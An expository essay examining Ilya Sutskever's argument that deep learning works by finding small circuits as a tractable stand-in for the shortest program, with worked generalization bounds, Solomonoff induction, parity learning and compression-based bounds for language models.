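# Small circuits versus short programs: Ilya Sutskever's explanation of why deep learning works

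## The argument, and why the shortest program would predict best

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. A neural network is in effect a very large arithmetic formula. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, combines them layer by layer in simple units, and outputs numbers, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. The output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and training sets the weights so that the outputs match a collection of examples. The goal is generalization, which means doing well on data not used in training. It is not obvious why generalization should happen, because a network with millions of weights can match the same examples in an enormous number of ways, many of which would be useless on a new photograph.

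One compact explanation comes from a guest lecture at MIT. Ilya Sutskever (2018), in *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, spent the opening minutes on why deep learning works at all, before turning to the research in the title. Sutskever was a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI and at that time its research director. His argument comes down to four premises:

1. The shortest program that fits the data generalizes best.
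2. Nobody can find that program.
3. Backpropagation can find a small circuit that fits the data.
4. Deep circuits can compute enough to be worth finding.

A program here is a finite string of instructions for a general-purpose computer, and its length is the number of bits in it. A program can loop, so even a short one can run for any number of steps. A circuit is a fixed network of simple units without loops. Its size is the number of units, and its depth is the number of steps from input to output, so a circuit of depth 50 stops after 50 steps. An ordinary layered neural network is a circuit. Its units resemble threshold neurons, which output 1 when the weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set value and 0 otherwise.

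Backpropagation computes how a small change in each weight would change the network's error. Gradient descent uses this information to move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats. Sutskever, like many practitioners, calls the two together "backprop". He describes training as solving a large set of equations, one per example, of the form f(xᵢ, θ) = yᵢ, where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the right answer and θ stands for all the weights. He concedes that training does not always succeed, because finding the best small circuit is hard in the worst case, but holds that it succeeds on the data people care about.

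He says deep learning needs a model class that is both "worth optimizing" and "optimizable". Programs meet only the first condition.

Sutskever had been drawing this distinction for some years. Michael Guerzhoy used a set of Sutskever's slides in a University of Toronto course in the winter of 2016. The slides, *Overview* (Guerzhoy and Sutskever, 2016), list the programming language Python under "powerful but not (computer) learnable", because no learning algorithm could take lots of inputs and outputs and produce the Python code that connects them. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability, is under the opposite heading, along with neural networks that are not deep enough. Language models now write Python very well, but they are themselves trained circuits, so the example is less outdated than it might seem. A year before the course, Sutskever's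 guest post *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning* had used the words "powerful" and "trainable" for the same two properties.

The slides also contain an argument for depth. A human neuron fires at most 100 times a second, and people solve simple perceptual tasks in a tenth of a second, so the brain has time for about ten firings in a row. A big network with ten layers should therefore be able to do the same tasks. In *Deep Learning*, a 2020 podcast, Sutskever recalled concluding from this that training a very big network on lots of labelled data "must succeed". That year he also qualified the word "small" in his account of circuits.

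The shortest program does not appear in the slides. In the 2018 lecture, it serves to explain why fitting old data should help with new data. A network that was only powerful and trainable would match its examples but might not predict anything else.

### What a short program guarantees

Sutskever says the claim about the shortest program is "a mathematical theorem", or at least becomes a precise one after "a little bit of modification". Two quite different theorems could be the basis for the claim, and neither is exactly what he said.

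Sutskever's intuition is that a program much shorter than the data it prints must exploit some regularity in the data, and that the shortest such program exploits all the regularity there is. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. Sutskever returned to this quantity in a 2023 talk. A string of a million zeros has a tiny K because a one-line loop prints it, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K of about a million. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself. This is the exact version of Sutskever's remark that data with no shorter program is "totally random".

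Most people, however, take generalization to mean answering questions about new inputs, rather than printing the data. In computational learning theory, Blumer and colleagues (1987) showed in *Occam's Razor* that any efficient method of finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the observations is also an efficient learning method. The core of the proof is short, and the version below follows the chapter in Kearns and Vazirani's textbook (1994) that is also called *Occam's Razor*.

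Suppose that a program maps each input to an answer, and that it fits when it gets all m training examples right. Suppose also that the examples come independently from one fixed distribution. Now take a single bad program, one that errs on a fresh example with probability greater than ε. The chance that it gets one random example right is below 1 − ε, so the chance that it gets all m right is below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of at most L bits. The chance that any bad program among them fits all the examples is therefore below 2^(L+1) · e^(−εm). Set that equal to a small number δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every program of at most L bits that fits the m examples has

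error ≤ ((L + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With m = 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01 (99% confidence), the right-hand side is about 0.007 for a program of 1,000 bits, so the program errs on at most 0.7% of new cases. For a program of 1,000,000 bits it is about 6.9, which gives no information because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound passes 50%, the error rate of coin-flipping on yes-or-no questions, at about 72,000 bits, or 9 kilobytes.

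The same formula gives no useful guarantee for pure memorization. A program can always fit the examples by storing them in a table, but as Kearns and Vazirani note, the table takes n + 1 bits per example for inputs of n bits. L is then larger than m, so the bound exceeds 1 however many examples there are.

The bound covers every short program that fits the data, so finding the shortest is unnecessary. A program twice as long as the shortest has an error bound roughly twice as large, which may be acceptable. The counting does not depend on loops or other features specific to programs, so it works for any list of hypotheses with short descriptions, including circuits. Sutskever's 2015 post applied a theorem of this kind to neural networks by counting 32 bits for each weight. This seems only to help his argument, since it extends the guarantee from programs nobody can find to circuits that training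 does find.

However, the bound limits how large a program's error can be, but does not rank programs by their actual error. If two programs fit the data, the longer one may still be the true rule, so the bound does not support the word "best" in Sutskever's premise.

The conditions are also restrictive. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, a paper in the philosophy of science, describes the setting as constrained, with noiseless samples that are independent and identically distributed. Noise is the lesser problem, because similar bounds exist for programs that fit most of the examples. The distribution matters more, because "error" in the formula means error on new cases from the same source as the training examples. Even a very short program that sorts daytime photographs perfectly has no guarantee for photographs taken at night. Later in the lecture, when discussing systems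 that learn how to learn, Sutskever calls the need for matching training and test distributions "a real limitation", and it limits his opening theorem just as much.

### The weighted vote of all programs

The other theorem is closer to the word "best". Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of algorithmic probability in the 1960s, proposed to predict with all programs at once. Feed a universal computer a stream of coin flips as its program. The probability that its output begins with the string x is

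M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x (leaving out any that merely add unused bits to a shorter one), and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. To get the probability that the next bit is 1, divide M(x1), the weight of the programs whose output continues x with a 1, by M(x). This procedure is Solomonoff induction.

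Its total error is limited if some computable random process μ generates the sequence. Let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities of μ, and let the error at each step be the squared difference between the predicted probability and the true one. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) gives Solomonoff's 1978 result that the expected total error over the whole infinite sequence is at most K(μ)(ln 2)/2. If the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, this limit is about 347. A prediction that misses the true probability by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such misses is at most about 35,000. The process only has to be computable, which Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, call "a very weak condition", and the observations need not be independent.

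But Solomonoff's theorem is about the weighted vote, not the single program in Sutskever's premise. A simplified case shows how much this difference matters. Suppose the sequence involves no chance and its shortest program is K bits long.

The vote predicts whichever next bit has more weight behind it. Each wrong prediction eliminates programs that held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at 1 or less and can never fall below 2^(−K), the weight of the true program, so the vote makes at most K mistakes. The alternative is to predict with the shortest program that has fitted so far. A mistake may then eliminate only that program, and there may be nearly 2^K shorter programs to eliminate before reaching the true one. With K = 20, the vote makes at most 20 mistakes, while the bound for using the shortest program is about a million.

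Poland and Hutter proved that the gap persists in general. They studied minimum description length, which picks the single model that minimizes the length of the model plus the length of the data given the model. Its total squared error has a bound of order 2^K(μ), exponentially worse than the bound for the vote, and they showed by example that no better general bound exists. The example has N possible sequences with equal weights. The true sequence is all 1s, and each rival starts with 1s and switches permanently to 0s at a different point. At each of the first N − 1 steps, one rival switches, and its description is exactly as long as that of the true sequence. A predictor that compares only the best description of each continuation therefore gives 0 and 1 equal odds each time. For N = 1,000, its squared errors add up to about 500. The vote gives the switching rival only its share among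 all the sequences that still fit the data, which keeps the total below 1.3.

The purest version of the idea, predicting with only the shortest program that prints the data so far, does no better. Hutter (2005) analysed this method in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*. For a sequence with a 500-bit program, his bound does not rule out the method giving full probability to a wrong continuation at each of the first 2⁵⁰⁰ steps. If the process involves chance, the predictions may never settle on the right probabilities. Hutter does not suggest that such failures happen for sequences that occur in practice.

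Practical deep learning is on the weaker side of this divide. Training usually produces one network rather than a vote over all networks. Poland and Hutter count a neural network with a suitable penalty against overfitting as a search for one minimum-length description.

This does not conflict with the bound for short hypotheses. In the switching sequences, no amount of past data could rule out the rival that was about to switch. With independent examples from one distribution, a program that will often be wrong would almost certainly have been wrong already. Poland and Hutter report that in the independent case, given a mild condition on the weights, the error of the single best description shrinks quickly. So Sutskever's premise is defensible in a more modest form than he gave it: on independent data from a stable source, a program that fits and is short enough will generalize well. If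 anything can be called the best possible predictor, it is the vote rather than the shortest program.

### Short in which language?

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. A task that takes one line in Python may take pages in machine code, and someone could design a language in which a single instruction prints a particular data set. But a program in one language will run in another if an interpreter is added, and the interpreter has the same length whatever the program. The Kolmogorov complexities of a data set in two languages therefore never differ by more than a fixed number of bits, whatever the data set.

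This reply is good for large data sets but rather weak for small ones. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits and there are 1,000 examples, the interpreter alone adds about 6.9 to the error bound above, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. The bound also holds only if the language is chosen before the data come in. Otherwise, one could pick the language with the made-to-order instruction and "explain" anything in a few bits.

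The extra constant matters more when predicting with only the single shortest program, because the error bound is exponential in program length, so c extra bits multiply it by 2^c. Hutter constructed a universal computer that runs any ordinary program after a 64-bit prefix, so the constant is only 64 bits. Every other 64-bit word is a complete program on this computer. One prints zeros forever, and each of the rest prints a different number of zeros followed by a 1. If the true sequence is all zeros, then at each of the first 2⁶⁴ − 2 steps some program that is about to print a 1 is exactly as short as the one that prints only zeros. By Hutter's count, prediction by the shortest program therefore makes 2⁶⁴ − 2 errors. The same change has little effect on the weighted vote, because the constant is only added to its bound.

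### Why nobody can find it

Sutskever told his audience that finding the best short program is impossible "at least given today's tools and understanding". For the very shortest program, that qualification is unnecessary. A short proof shows that no algorithm can compute K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x, for every x.

Suppose there were such an algorithm. Another program could use it to go through all strings in order of length, compute K for each, and print the first string whose complexity exceeds one million bits. Such a string exists, because there are infinitely many strings but only finitely many programs of up to a million bits. If the algorithm and the loop around it take 10,000 bits, and writing the number one million takes about 20 more, then a program of about 10,020 bits prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.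 If the algorithm is longer, replacing one million with a large enough number gives the same contradiction. Solomonoff's sum can't be computed for a related reason. Hutter and colleagues point to the halting problem. No general method can tell whether a given program will ever finish, so one can approximate the sum from below but can't compute it exactly.

This does not quite settle the practical question, since the bound for short hypotheses does not require the shortest program. One could limit the running time, try every program of up to L bits, and keep the shortest that fits. This procedure is computable, and people could actually run it for very small L. At L = 1,000, though, there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ programs to try, so the obstacle becomes the amount of computation. Sutskever's hedge about present tools is right here, because a clever search might skip nearly all of the candidates.

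Sutskever's second reason is that clever searches fail because a small change to a program can change its behaviour completely. "The space of all programs is a very nasty space", he said. He gave the example of a loop, where altering one instruction affects every pass. A program that is one character away from perfect may print garbage or run for ever, so you can learn little from its output about how close it is. Gradient descent needs a small change in the object being adjusted to produce a small change in error. In the question period, Sutskever said that evolutionary methods, which try random variations and keep the better ones, might be worth considering for "a small, compact object, like a piece of code", though he said nobody had yet evolved a useful one as of 2018.

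## Why small circuits can often be found, and what they can compute

A small circuit is also a short program, so the error bound for short programs applies to it. *Lecture 2* (Rao, 2021) describes a circuit as a program in a very simple language where every line is an assignment, such as y₅ = y₁ OR y₂. Each line names an operation and two earlier lines or inputs. With 24 input bits and 1,000 lines, a line can refer to at most 1,024 things, so each reference takes 10 bits. Choosing one of the 16 possible operations on two bits takes another 4, for a total of 24 bits per line, or 24,000 bits for the whole circuit. With a million examples, the bound limits the error to about 1.7%, at 99% confidence.

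Describing a circuit of s units with a few inputs each generally takes s log s bits, up to a constant factor. The units of a neural network often have many inputs, each with a weight, so counting connections makes more sense there than counting units.

A short program doesn't always have a small equivalent circuit, because programs can loop. A few lines of code can run for a billion steps, but a circuit without loops needs separate units for each step. A circuit's wires are also fixed, while the place in memory that a program reads next may depend on the data. A naive circuit therefore rebuilds the whole memory at every step, which can take about T² units for T steps. *Relations Among Complexity Measures* (Pippenger and Fischer, 1979) showed that about T log T units are enough for a simple sequential machine.

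The computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog post *oblivious turing machines and a crock* (2009) breaks the better method into two parts. The first is to rewrite the program so that the memory locations it visits at each step are the same for every input. This lengthens a run of T steps by a factor of about log T, so a billion steps become about 30 billion. The second is to turn the rewritten program into a circuit. Because the circuit's builder knows in advance where each step reads and writes, each step needs only a fixed number of units.

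Unrolling is only one way to build a circuit, and a slow program may have a fast equivalent, but a counting argument proves that some short programs have no small circuit. There are far more yes-or-no functions of 40 bits than circuits with 6.8 billion two-input gates, so some of these functions have no circuit of that size. A short program can compute one of them by going through all the functions in order, checking each against every circuit of that size, and using the first function that none of these circuits computes. The program would fit on a page but would take far too long to run in practice.

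Circuit size therefore reflects a program's running time as well as its length. This makes the analogy in Sutskever's lecture less exact, because the shortest program can use any computable regularity in the data, while a small circuit can use only those that are quick to compute. The difference may not matter much for perception, if he is right that people perceive things in the time a neuron takes to fire about ten times. A circuit also accepts inputs of only one size. One program can sort lists of any length, but a circuit built to sort ten numbers can't sort eleven.

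### Sorting in two hidden layers

To show how much a shallow network can do, Sutskever said in the lecture that a network with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) can sort n numbers, although students learn that sorting takes about log n parallel steps. He explained that threshold neurons do "a little bit more work" per step than ordinary logic gates. A construction for sorting n numbers of n bits each shows what that extra work is.

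The first hidden layer compares every number with every other. A number is a weighted sum of its bits, so one threshold neuron can test whether a is larger than b. For three-bit numbers, the neuron gives the bits of a the weights 4, 2 and 1, gives the bits of b the weights −4, −2 and −1, and fires if the total is at least 1. If two numbers are equal, the one earlier in the list counts as the larger. Other neurons in this layer copy the input bits so that the next layer can use them.

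The second hidden layer has one neuron for each combination of number i, rank r and bit position k. The neuron fires if number i is larger than at least r others and bit k of number i is 1. This again takes one weighted sum. The neuron adds the number of comparisons in which i is larger to N times bit k, and fires if the total is at least N + r. Number i can be larger in at most N − 1 comparisons, so the neuron never fires when the bit is 0.

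For example, the numbers 5, 2 and 7 are 101, 010 and 111 in binary. The 5 is larger than one other number, the 2 is larger than none, and the 7 is larger than two. The table shows how many second-layer neurons fire for each rank and bit position.

| Larger than at least | Fours bit | Twos bit | Ones bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 others | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 other | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 others | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 others | 0 | 0 | 0 |

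Subtracting from each row the row below it gives 010, 101 and 111, which are 2, 5 and 7 in order. This works because a number that is larger than exactly r others counts in row r but not in row r + 1, while every other number counts in both rows or in neither. The output layer only has to do these subtractions.

*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) cites this sorting result and describes the network as having "only 2 hidden layers of quadratic size", without specifying whether that means quadratic in N or in the number of input bits, N². In the construction above, the first layer is quadratic in N, but the second has N³ neurons, which is less than quadratic in the number of input bits. For ten 6-bit numbers, the layers have 150 and 600 neurons.

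According to *Depth Efficient Neural Networks for Division and Related Problems* (1993), a network with two hidden layers and an output layer can sort n n-bit numbers with a polynomial number of units, and no shallower network of polynomial size can. The paper also gives a depth-4 network for division. Polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need a depth that grows with the length of the numbers, even if each gate can take any number of inputs. This contrast assumes that a threshold neuron takes about as much computation as a logic gate, which is rather generous to the neuron. In a neuron that compares two numbers, the weights double with every bit, so for 64-bit numbers the largest weight is 2⁶³ times the smallest, while standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic keeps only about 24 significant bits.

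The existence of a sorting circuit does not mean that training will find one. Sutskever wrote in 2015 that he had found the theorem so shocking that he trained a small network to sort ten 6-bit numbers, "which was easy to do to my surprise". *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non-Local Tasks*, a 2021 paper, describes a search for the smallest fully connected networks that could learn to sort from examples. The search got no further than five numbers, because success depended so heavily on the random initial weights. Sutskever did not say that his network was as small as possible, so the two reports are compatible. Together they suggest that the smallest network capable of a task may be hard to train.

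### Training as circuit search

In the lecture, Sutskever calls the problem that backpropagation solves "circuit search". Once someone has chosen the units and the possible connections, the weights determine which function the network computes. A weight of zero removes a connection, and other settings make a neuron act as an AND or an OR of its inputs. Each setting of the weights is thus one circuit from an enormous collection, and gradient descent moves through the collection in small steps. True threshold neurons are unsuitable for this because most small changes to their weights do not change their output, so practical networks use units that respond more gradually.

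Sutskever hypothesized that the search works because a network starts with the most "blatant" correlations between input and output, a view he said many other scientists shared. The network uses some hidden units to detect these correlations, those units make subtler correlations visible, and so on. In sorting, for example, the top bit of a number gives a good deal of information about its place in the sorted list, so a network can lower its error by using the top bits alone, before it learns to use the rest.

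Nothing in this procedure looks for the smallest circuit. Plain gradient descent lowers the error of a network whose size somebody has already chosen.

Gradient descent is also not guaranteed to find good weights when they exist. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that training is NP-complete even for a network of three threshold neurons, two of them hidden. It is easy to check whether given weights fit all the examples, but a fast method that always finds such weights would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem intractable, such as hard scheduling problems. Sutskever mentioned this kind of result in the questions after the lecture, but added that "we just try gradient descent anyway, and somehow it works".

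Finding the smallest circuit is hard too. In the Minimum Circuit Size Problem, the input is a complete table of a function's values and a number k, and the task is to decide whether a circuit of size k or less computes the function. Williams (2017) noted that nobody had proved this problem NP-hard, although a fast algorithm seems very unlikely because it would rule out pseudorandom functions, a basic tool of cryptography. Training data are more like a table with most of the entries missing. For tables with missing entries, a 2022 proof showed that finding the minimum circuit size is NP-hard under randomized reductions (the translation from other hard problems may use coin flips). The same proof also applies to finding the shortest program that fits partial data within a time limit.

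In the worst case, finding a small circuit is not clearly easier than finding a short program with a time limit. When Sutskever calls program search "computationally intractable" and then says that "you can just find the best small circuit", he compares the worst case for programs with ordinary practice for circuits. Circuits differ from programs in that a small change to a circuit usually changes its behavior only slightly. Gradient descent can therefore improve a circuit through small adjustments, but whether it finds a good one depends on the data.

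### Parity, a small circuit that training misses

A small circuit can compute the parity of a set of bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. For ten bits, ten hidden threshold neurons are enough. The first fires if at least one bit is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output adds the odd-numbered neurons and subtracts the even-numbered ones. With more layers, fewer neurons are needed. Siu, Roychowdhury and Kailath showed that a network of depth d + 1 can compute the parity of n bits with a number of units proportional to d·n^(1/d), which is close to the minimum. For d = 2, this number grows as the square root of n.

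Now suppose there are 100 input bits, the answer is the parity of some ten of them, and the learner does not know which ten. Elementary algebra finds the ten quickly. Let aᵢ be 1 if bit i counts and 0 if not. Each example then gives one linear equation in the 100 unknowns aᵢ, with arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. About 110 random examples almost always determine the solution, and a computer finds it in roughly a million steps. A few wrong labels are enough to make this method fail.

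Gradient descent does much worse. Sutskever reported that he could train a network to compute the parity of 25 bits and of 29 bits, "but never for 31 bits". He explained that parity has no blatant correlations to start from. Someone who knows nine of the ten relevant bits still has only a 50% chance of guessing the answer, so a circuit that misses just one relevant bit has no lower error than one that ignores the input.

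A short calculation shows how hard it is for gradient descent to learn a parity of ten bits out of 100. For squared error, the slope that gradient descent follows depends on the right answers only through their correlation with g, where g is how fast the network's output changes as one weight changes. The parities of different sets of bits are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations of g with all possible parities add up to at most the average of g², just as the squared coordinates of a vector add up to its squared length. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten bits out of 100, so the typical squared correlation is at most about one part in 10¹³. A slope estimated from m examples has random noise with a squared size of about one part in m, so the noise would typically be larger than the signal until there were about 10¹³ examples. With three relevant bits there are only 161,700 possible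 sets, and the problem is manageable.

The third premise of the lecture therefore needs a condition. Backpropagation can find a small circuit when partly correct versions of that circuit already make fewer errors. Photographs and speech seem to meet this condition, since even a crude edge detector reduces errors, but parity does not. It is hard to know in advance whether a new task will. Sutskever admitted that we can predict whether a deep network will solve a given problem only by analogy with similar problems that networks have already solved. His explanation therefore works for past successes but is of little use for predicting new ones.

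Parity becomes much easier to learn if the training data include intermediate results. Suppose each example lists the parity of the relevant bits among the first input, the first two, and so on up to all 100. The network then only has to learn how each entry follows from the previous entry and one new bit, so it no longer has to find the ten relevant bits all at once.

### More steps than layers

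Depth limits what a network can compute, and better training can't remove that limit. A network with 50 layers gets 50 steps, however hard the question is. Threshold neurons can still do a lot in a few steps. Parekh, Phillips and colleagues (2018) list integer arithmetic, sorting and matrix multiplication among the tasks that threshold circuits can do at constant depth. But some simple programs seem to need more depth as their input grows. For example, a program with a single loop can track a ball under one of five cups through a list of rearrangements of any length. The standard conjecture is that no threshold circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can do this for every length.

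Sutskever was interested early on in models that compute in more sequential steps. In an interview with Beyer (2015), *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, he said that although neural networks are highly parallel, "it is its sequential nature that gives you the power", and that models capable of more sequential computation should do even better. Later that year, he and Łukasz Kaiser published *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015), which describes a network that applies the same layers repeatedly, more times for longer inputs. They trained it on simple tasks such as reversing a sequence of up to 41 symbols, and found no errors at any length they tested, up to 4,001. In the questions after the 2018 lecture, Sutskever predicted that a language model with a thousand layers would be "pretty amazing" if "it's the same layer" each time.

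By 2020, most language models were transformers, which apply a fixed stack of layers to each token (a word or part of a word). Sutskever said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that year that "some kind of recurrence" would very likely make a comeback.

Written reasoning is arguably that comeback. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If a model with 50 layers writes 1,000 tokens before its answer, the answer can depend on up to 50,000 steps in a row. In the cup problem, the model can write down where the ball is after each rearrangement, so it only has to work out one rearrangement at a time.

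When a model reasons in writing, every step uses the same weights. Unrolled, the whole computation is a very large circuit, but adding steps doesn't make its description longer. In this respect the model is closer to a program with a loop than to the circuits of the 2018 lecture.

It is also harder to train by backpropagation alone, because choosing a token is an all-or-nothing step with no slope to follow. Developers can train the model on worked examples, or use reinforcement learning, which lets the model try different lines of reasoning and makes the successful ones more likely. Later in the same lecture, Sutskever described reinforcement learning as "try something new" and do more of it if the result is better than expected.

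Trained networks have also made it more practical to search for programs. In the 2020 podcast, Sutskever expected that people would find programs by training a deep neural network to do it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works much like that. A user supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score it. Language models propose changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the better versions become the starting points for further changes. One result was a method of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record was 49, which comes from applying Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice.

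A language model has learned from a great deal of human code, so its edits are far more likely than random ones to produce programs that run, and those programs' scores can guide the search. AlphaEvolve still needs a task that a computer can score, and it does not look for the shortest program. But it uses circuits that backpropagation found to get useful results from the space of programs, which Sutskever called "a very nasty space".

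## Large networks and the information in their weights

The most serious objection to Sutskever's account is that successful networks are not small. In his 2021 talk *Compression Approaches to Generalization Questions in Deep Learning*, Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives the example of a network with 20 million weights and only 50,000 training images. At 32 bits per weight, the error bound for short programs is about 8,900, far above 1.

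Sutskever once relied on a rule of thumb that a network with more training examples than weights won't overfit, meaning it won't fit accidents of the training data that don't recur in new data. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, he called this theory "very incomplete" because networks with fewer examples than weights often generalize too.

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues took 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and replaced every label with a random one. A standard image network with about 1.65 million weights fitted the random labels perfectly but did no better than guessing on new photographs. When trained on the correct labels, the same network also fitted the training set perfectly, and it classified about 86% of new photographs correctly, even without the usual measures against overfitting. The size, training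 method and fit were the same in both cases, so they can't explain why the network generalized only with the correct labels.

Description length can still distinguish a network trained on correct labels from one trained on random labels. Anyone who has the photographs and the trained network can read off the training labels, so a network that fits random labels must contain them. Each random choice among ten labels takes about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 labels take about 166,000 bits. With a description length of L = 166,000 bits and m = 50,000 training examples, the error bound is 2.3, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. Correct labels depend on what is in the pictures, so a network may be able to produce them from a much shorter description. The experiment therefore rules out the number of weights as a measure of complexity, but not the number of bits needed to describe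 the network.

### Past the point of exact fit

Making a network larger can improve its generalization even after it is large enough to fit all its training data. Sutskever described this effect, known as double descent, in the podcast. A team that included him had recently found it in nearly all the practical deep learning systems they tried. As the network grows and the data set stays fixed, the error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak around the size at which the network can just fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. The peak almost disappears if training stops as soon as performance on held-out data starts to get worse.

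Sutskever's explanation comes from linear models. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, so exactly one line passes through two data points. If the points are at x = 1 and x = 1.1, raising the second point by 0.1 changes the slope by 1 and the prediction at x = 11 by 10. Because the model has just enough adjustable numbers to fit the data, it must also fit any random errors in them.

When a linear model has many more weights than examples, infinitely many solutions fit the data. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. If 100 weights contribute equally to one answer, an error of 1 in that answer moves each weight by only 0.01. Real networks are not linear, and Sutskever said it was hard to be sure what double descent means. But a solution that barely reacts to random quirks in the data can't contain much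 information about them, and he came to restate his whole argument this way.

### A large circuit with little in it

When the podcast's host brought up the search for small circuits, Sutskever said he now preferred the phrase "a large circuit whose weights contain a small amount of information". In 2018 he had not "fully internalized" the results on overparameterized networks, which have more weights than they need to fit their training data. He pictured training as a slow transfer of information from the data to the weights, with "somehow" not very much of it reaching them.

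The idea of limiting the information in a network's weights goes back at least to 1993, when Geoffrey Hinton, who later supervised Sutskever's doctorate, and Drew van Camp published *Keeping the Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They added random noise to the weights during training. If the network still works with a weight anywhere within an eighth of its plausible range, about three bits are enough to describe that weight. They trained the network to minimize both its errors and the number of bits needed to describe its weights. Sutskever goes further and thinks ordinary training leaves few bits in the weights even though it isn't designed to.

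To test this, we need to count the bits required to describe a network well enough to keep its performance. Exact compression is not much help, because much of what it keeps is random detail left over from the starting weights and the order of the training data. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) found that it can remove only about 4 or 5 of the 16 bits in which language models typically store each weight. An untrained network with a billion random weights takes almost no bits to describe, since the code for the architecture and the seed of the random number generator reproduce it exactly.

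Researchers therefore compress a trained network with some loss, count the bits, and put the number into a version of the bound for short hypotheses that allows training errors. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

For example, if a network gets 5% of a million training examples wrong and can be compressed to 100,000 bits, then with 99% confidence it will get at most about 24% of new cases wrong. The formula for this limit does not include the number of weights.

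### Counting bits in language models

In 2021, Arora still judged such bounds too weak to explain cases like his example. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. A bound is vacuous if blind guessing would satisfy it. Language models output probabilities, so the error here is a loss in bits. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, and giving equal probability to each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens results in a loss of 15.6 bits.

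They generated the starting weights from a seed and used fixed random matrices to compute all changes to those weights from a much shorter list of numbers, so they only had to train and store the short list. For a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, this gave a bound of 12.1 bits per token, compared with 70.8 for the ordinary version.

However, this guarantee applied to a model that compression had made too poor to be useful. Its loss on held-out text was 10.5 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary version, and it often wrote ungrammatical text.

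Such extreme compression was necessary because the tokens in a document depend on one another, so each whole document counted as only one example. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) used a theorem for dependent sequences that lets every token count as an example. They could then compress existing models enough just by rounding their weights. At 2 bits per weight, Meta's LLaMA2 with 7 billion weights takes roughly 14 billion bits, while their data set has 1.2 trillion tokens. The bound on the loss was 4.3 bits per token for this model and 6.4 for the version with 70 billion weights, compared with 15.0 for guessing. These models write well, but the guarantee covers only new continuations of contexts that are already in the data, which is narrower than what most people mean by generalization.

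LLaMA2 was trained on an unusually large amount of data for its size. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of openly available models, using about 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. They rounded the weights to 4 bits each, or 0.2 bits per training token. The rounding failed on the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion weights, so they left it out. In their illustration with typical values and 3 bits per weight, loss on new tokens could exceed the training loss of about 2.9 bits by as much as about 2.6 bits.

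Finzi and colleagues also tried to measure Sutskever's transfer of information directly. Suppose the network's loss on a token is 5 bits just before training on it, and the finished network's loss on the same token is 3 bits. The 2-bit difference counts as information learned. Adding up these differences over the whole training run gives an estimate of the information in the final weights. For the Pythia models, this estimate was larger than the count from rounding, though it grew more slowly with model size.

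Finzi also co-wrote *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which describes this method as a heuristic and a crude estimate. Yang, Shi and colleagues have since given it some support in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026). They proved that for networks that nearly fit their training data, the expected value of this sum is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights. On two standard sets of small photographs, including the one that Zhang and colleagues had relabelled, the sum had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance.

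*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest count so far of the information in a network's weights. A student network proposes training texts from its own predictions, and a teacher network, which learns from real data, picks among them. Anyone with the same random seed can regenerate the proposals, so a description of the student only has to record which ones the teacher picked. If the two networks' predictions agree, the teacher can pick an early proposal, which takes very few bits to record, while picking the thousandth takes about ten.

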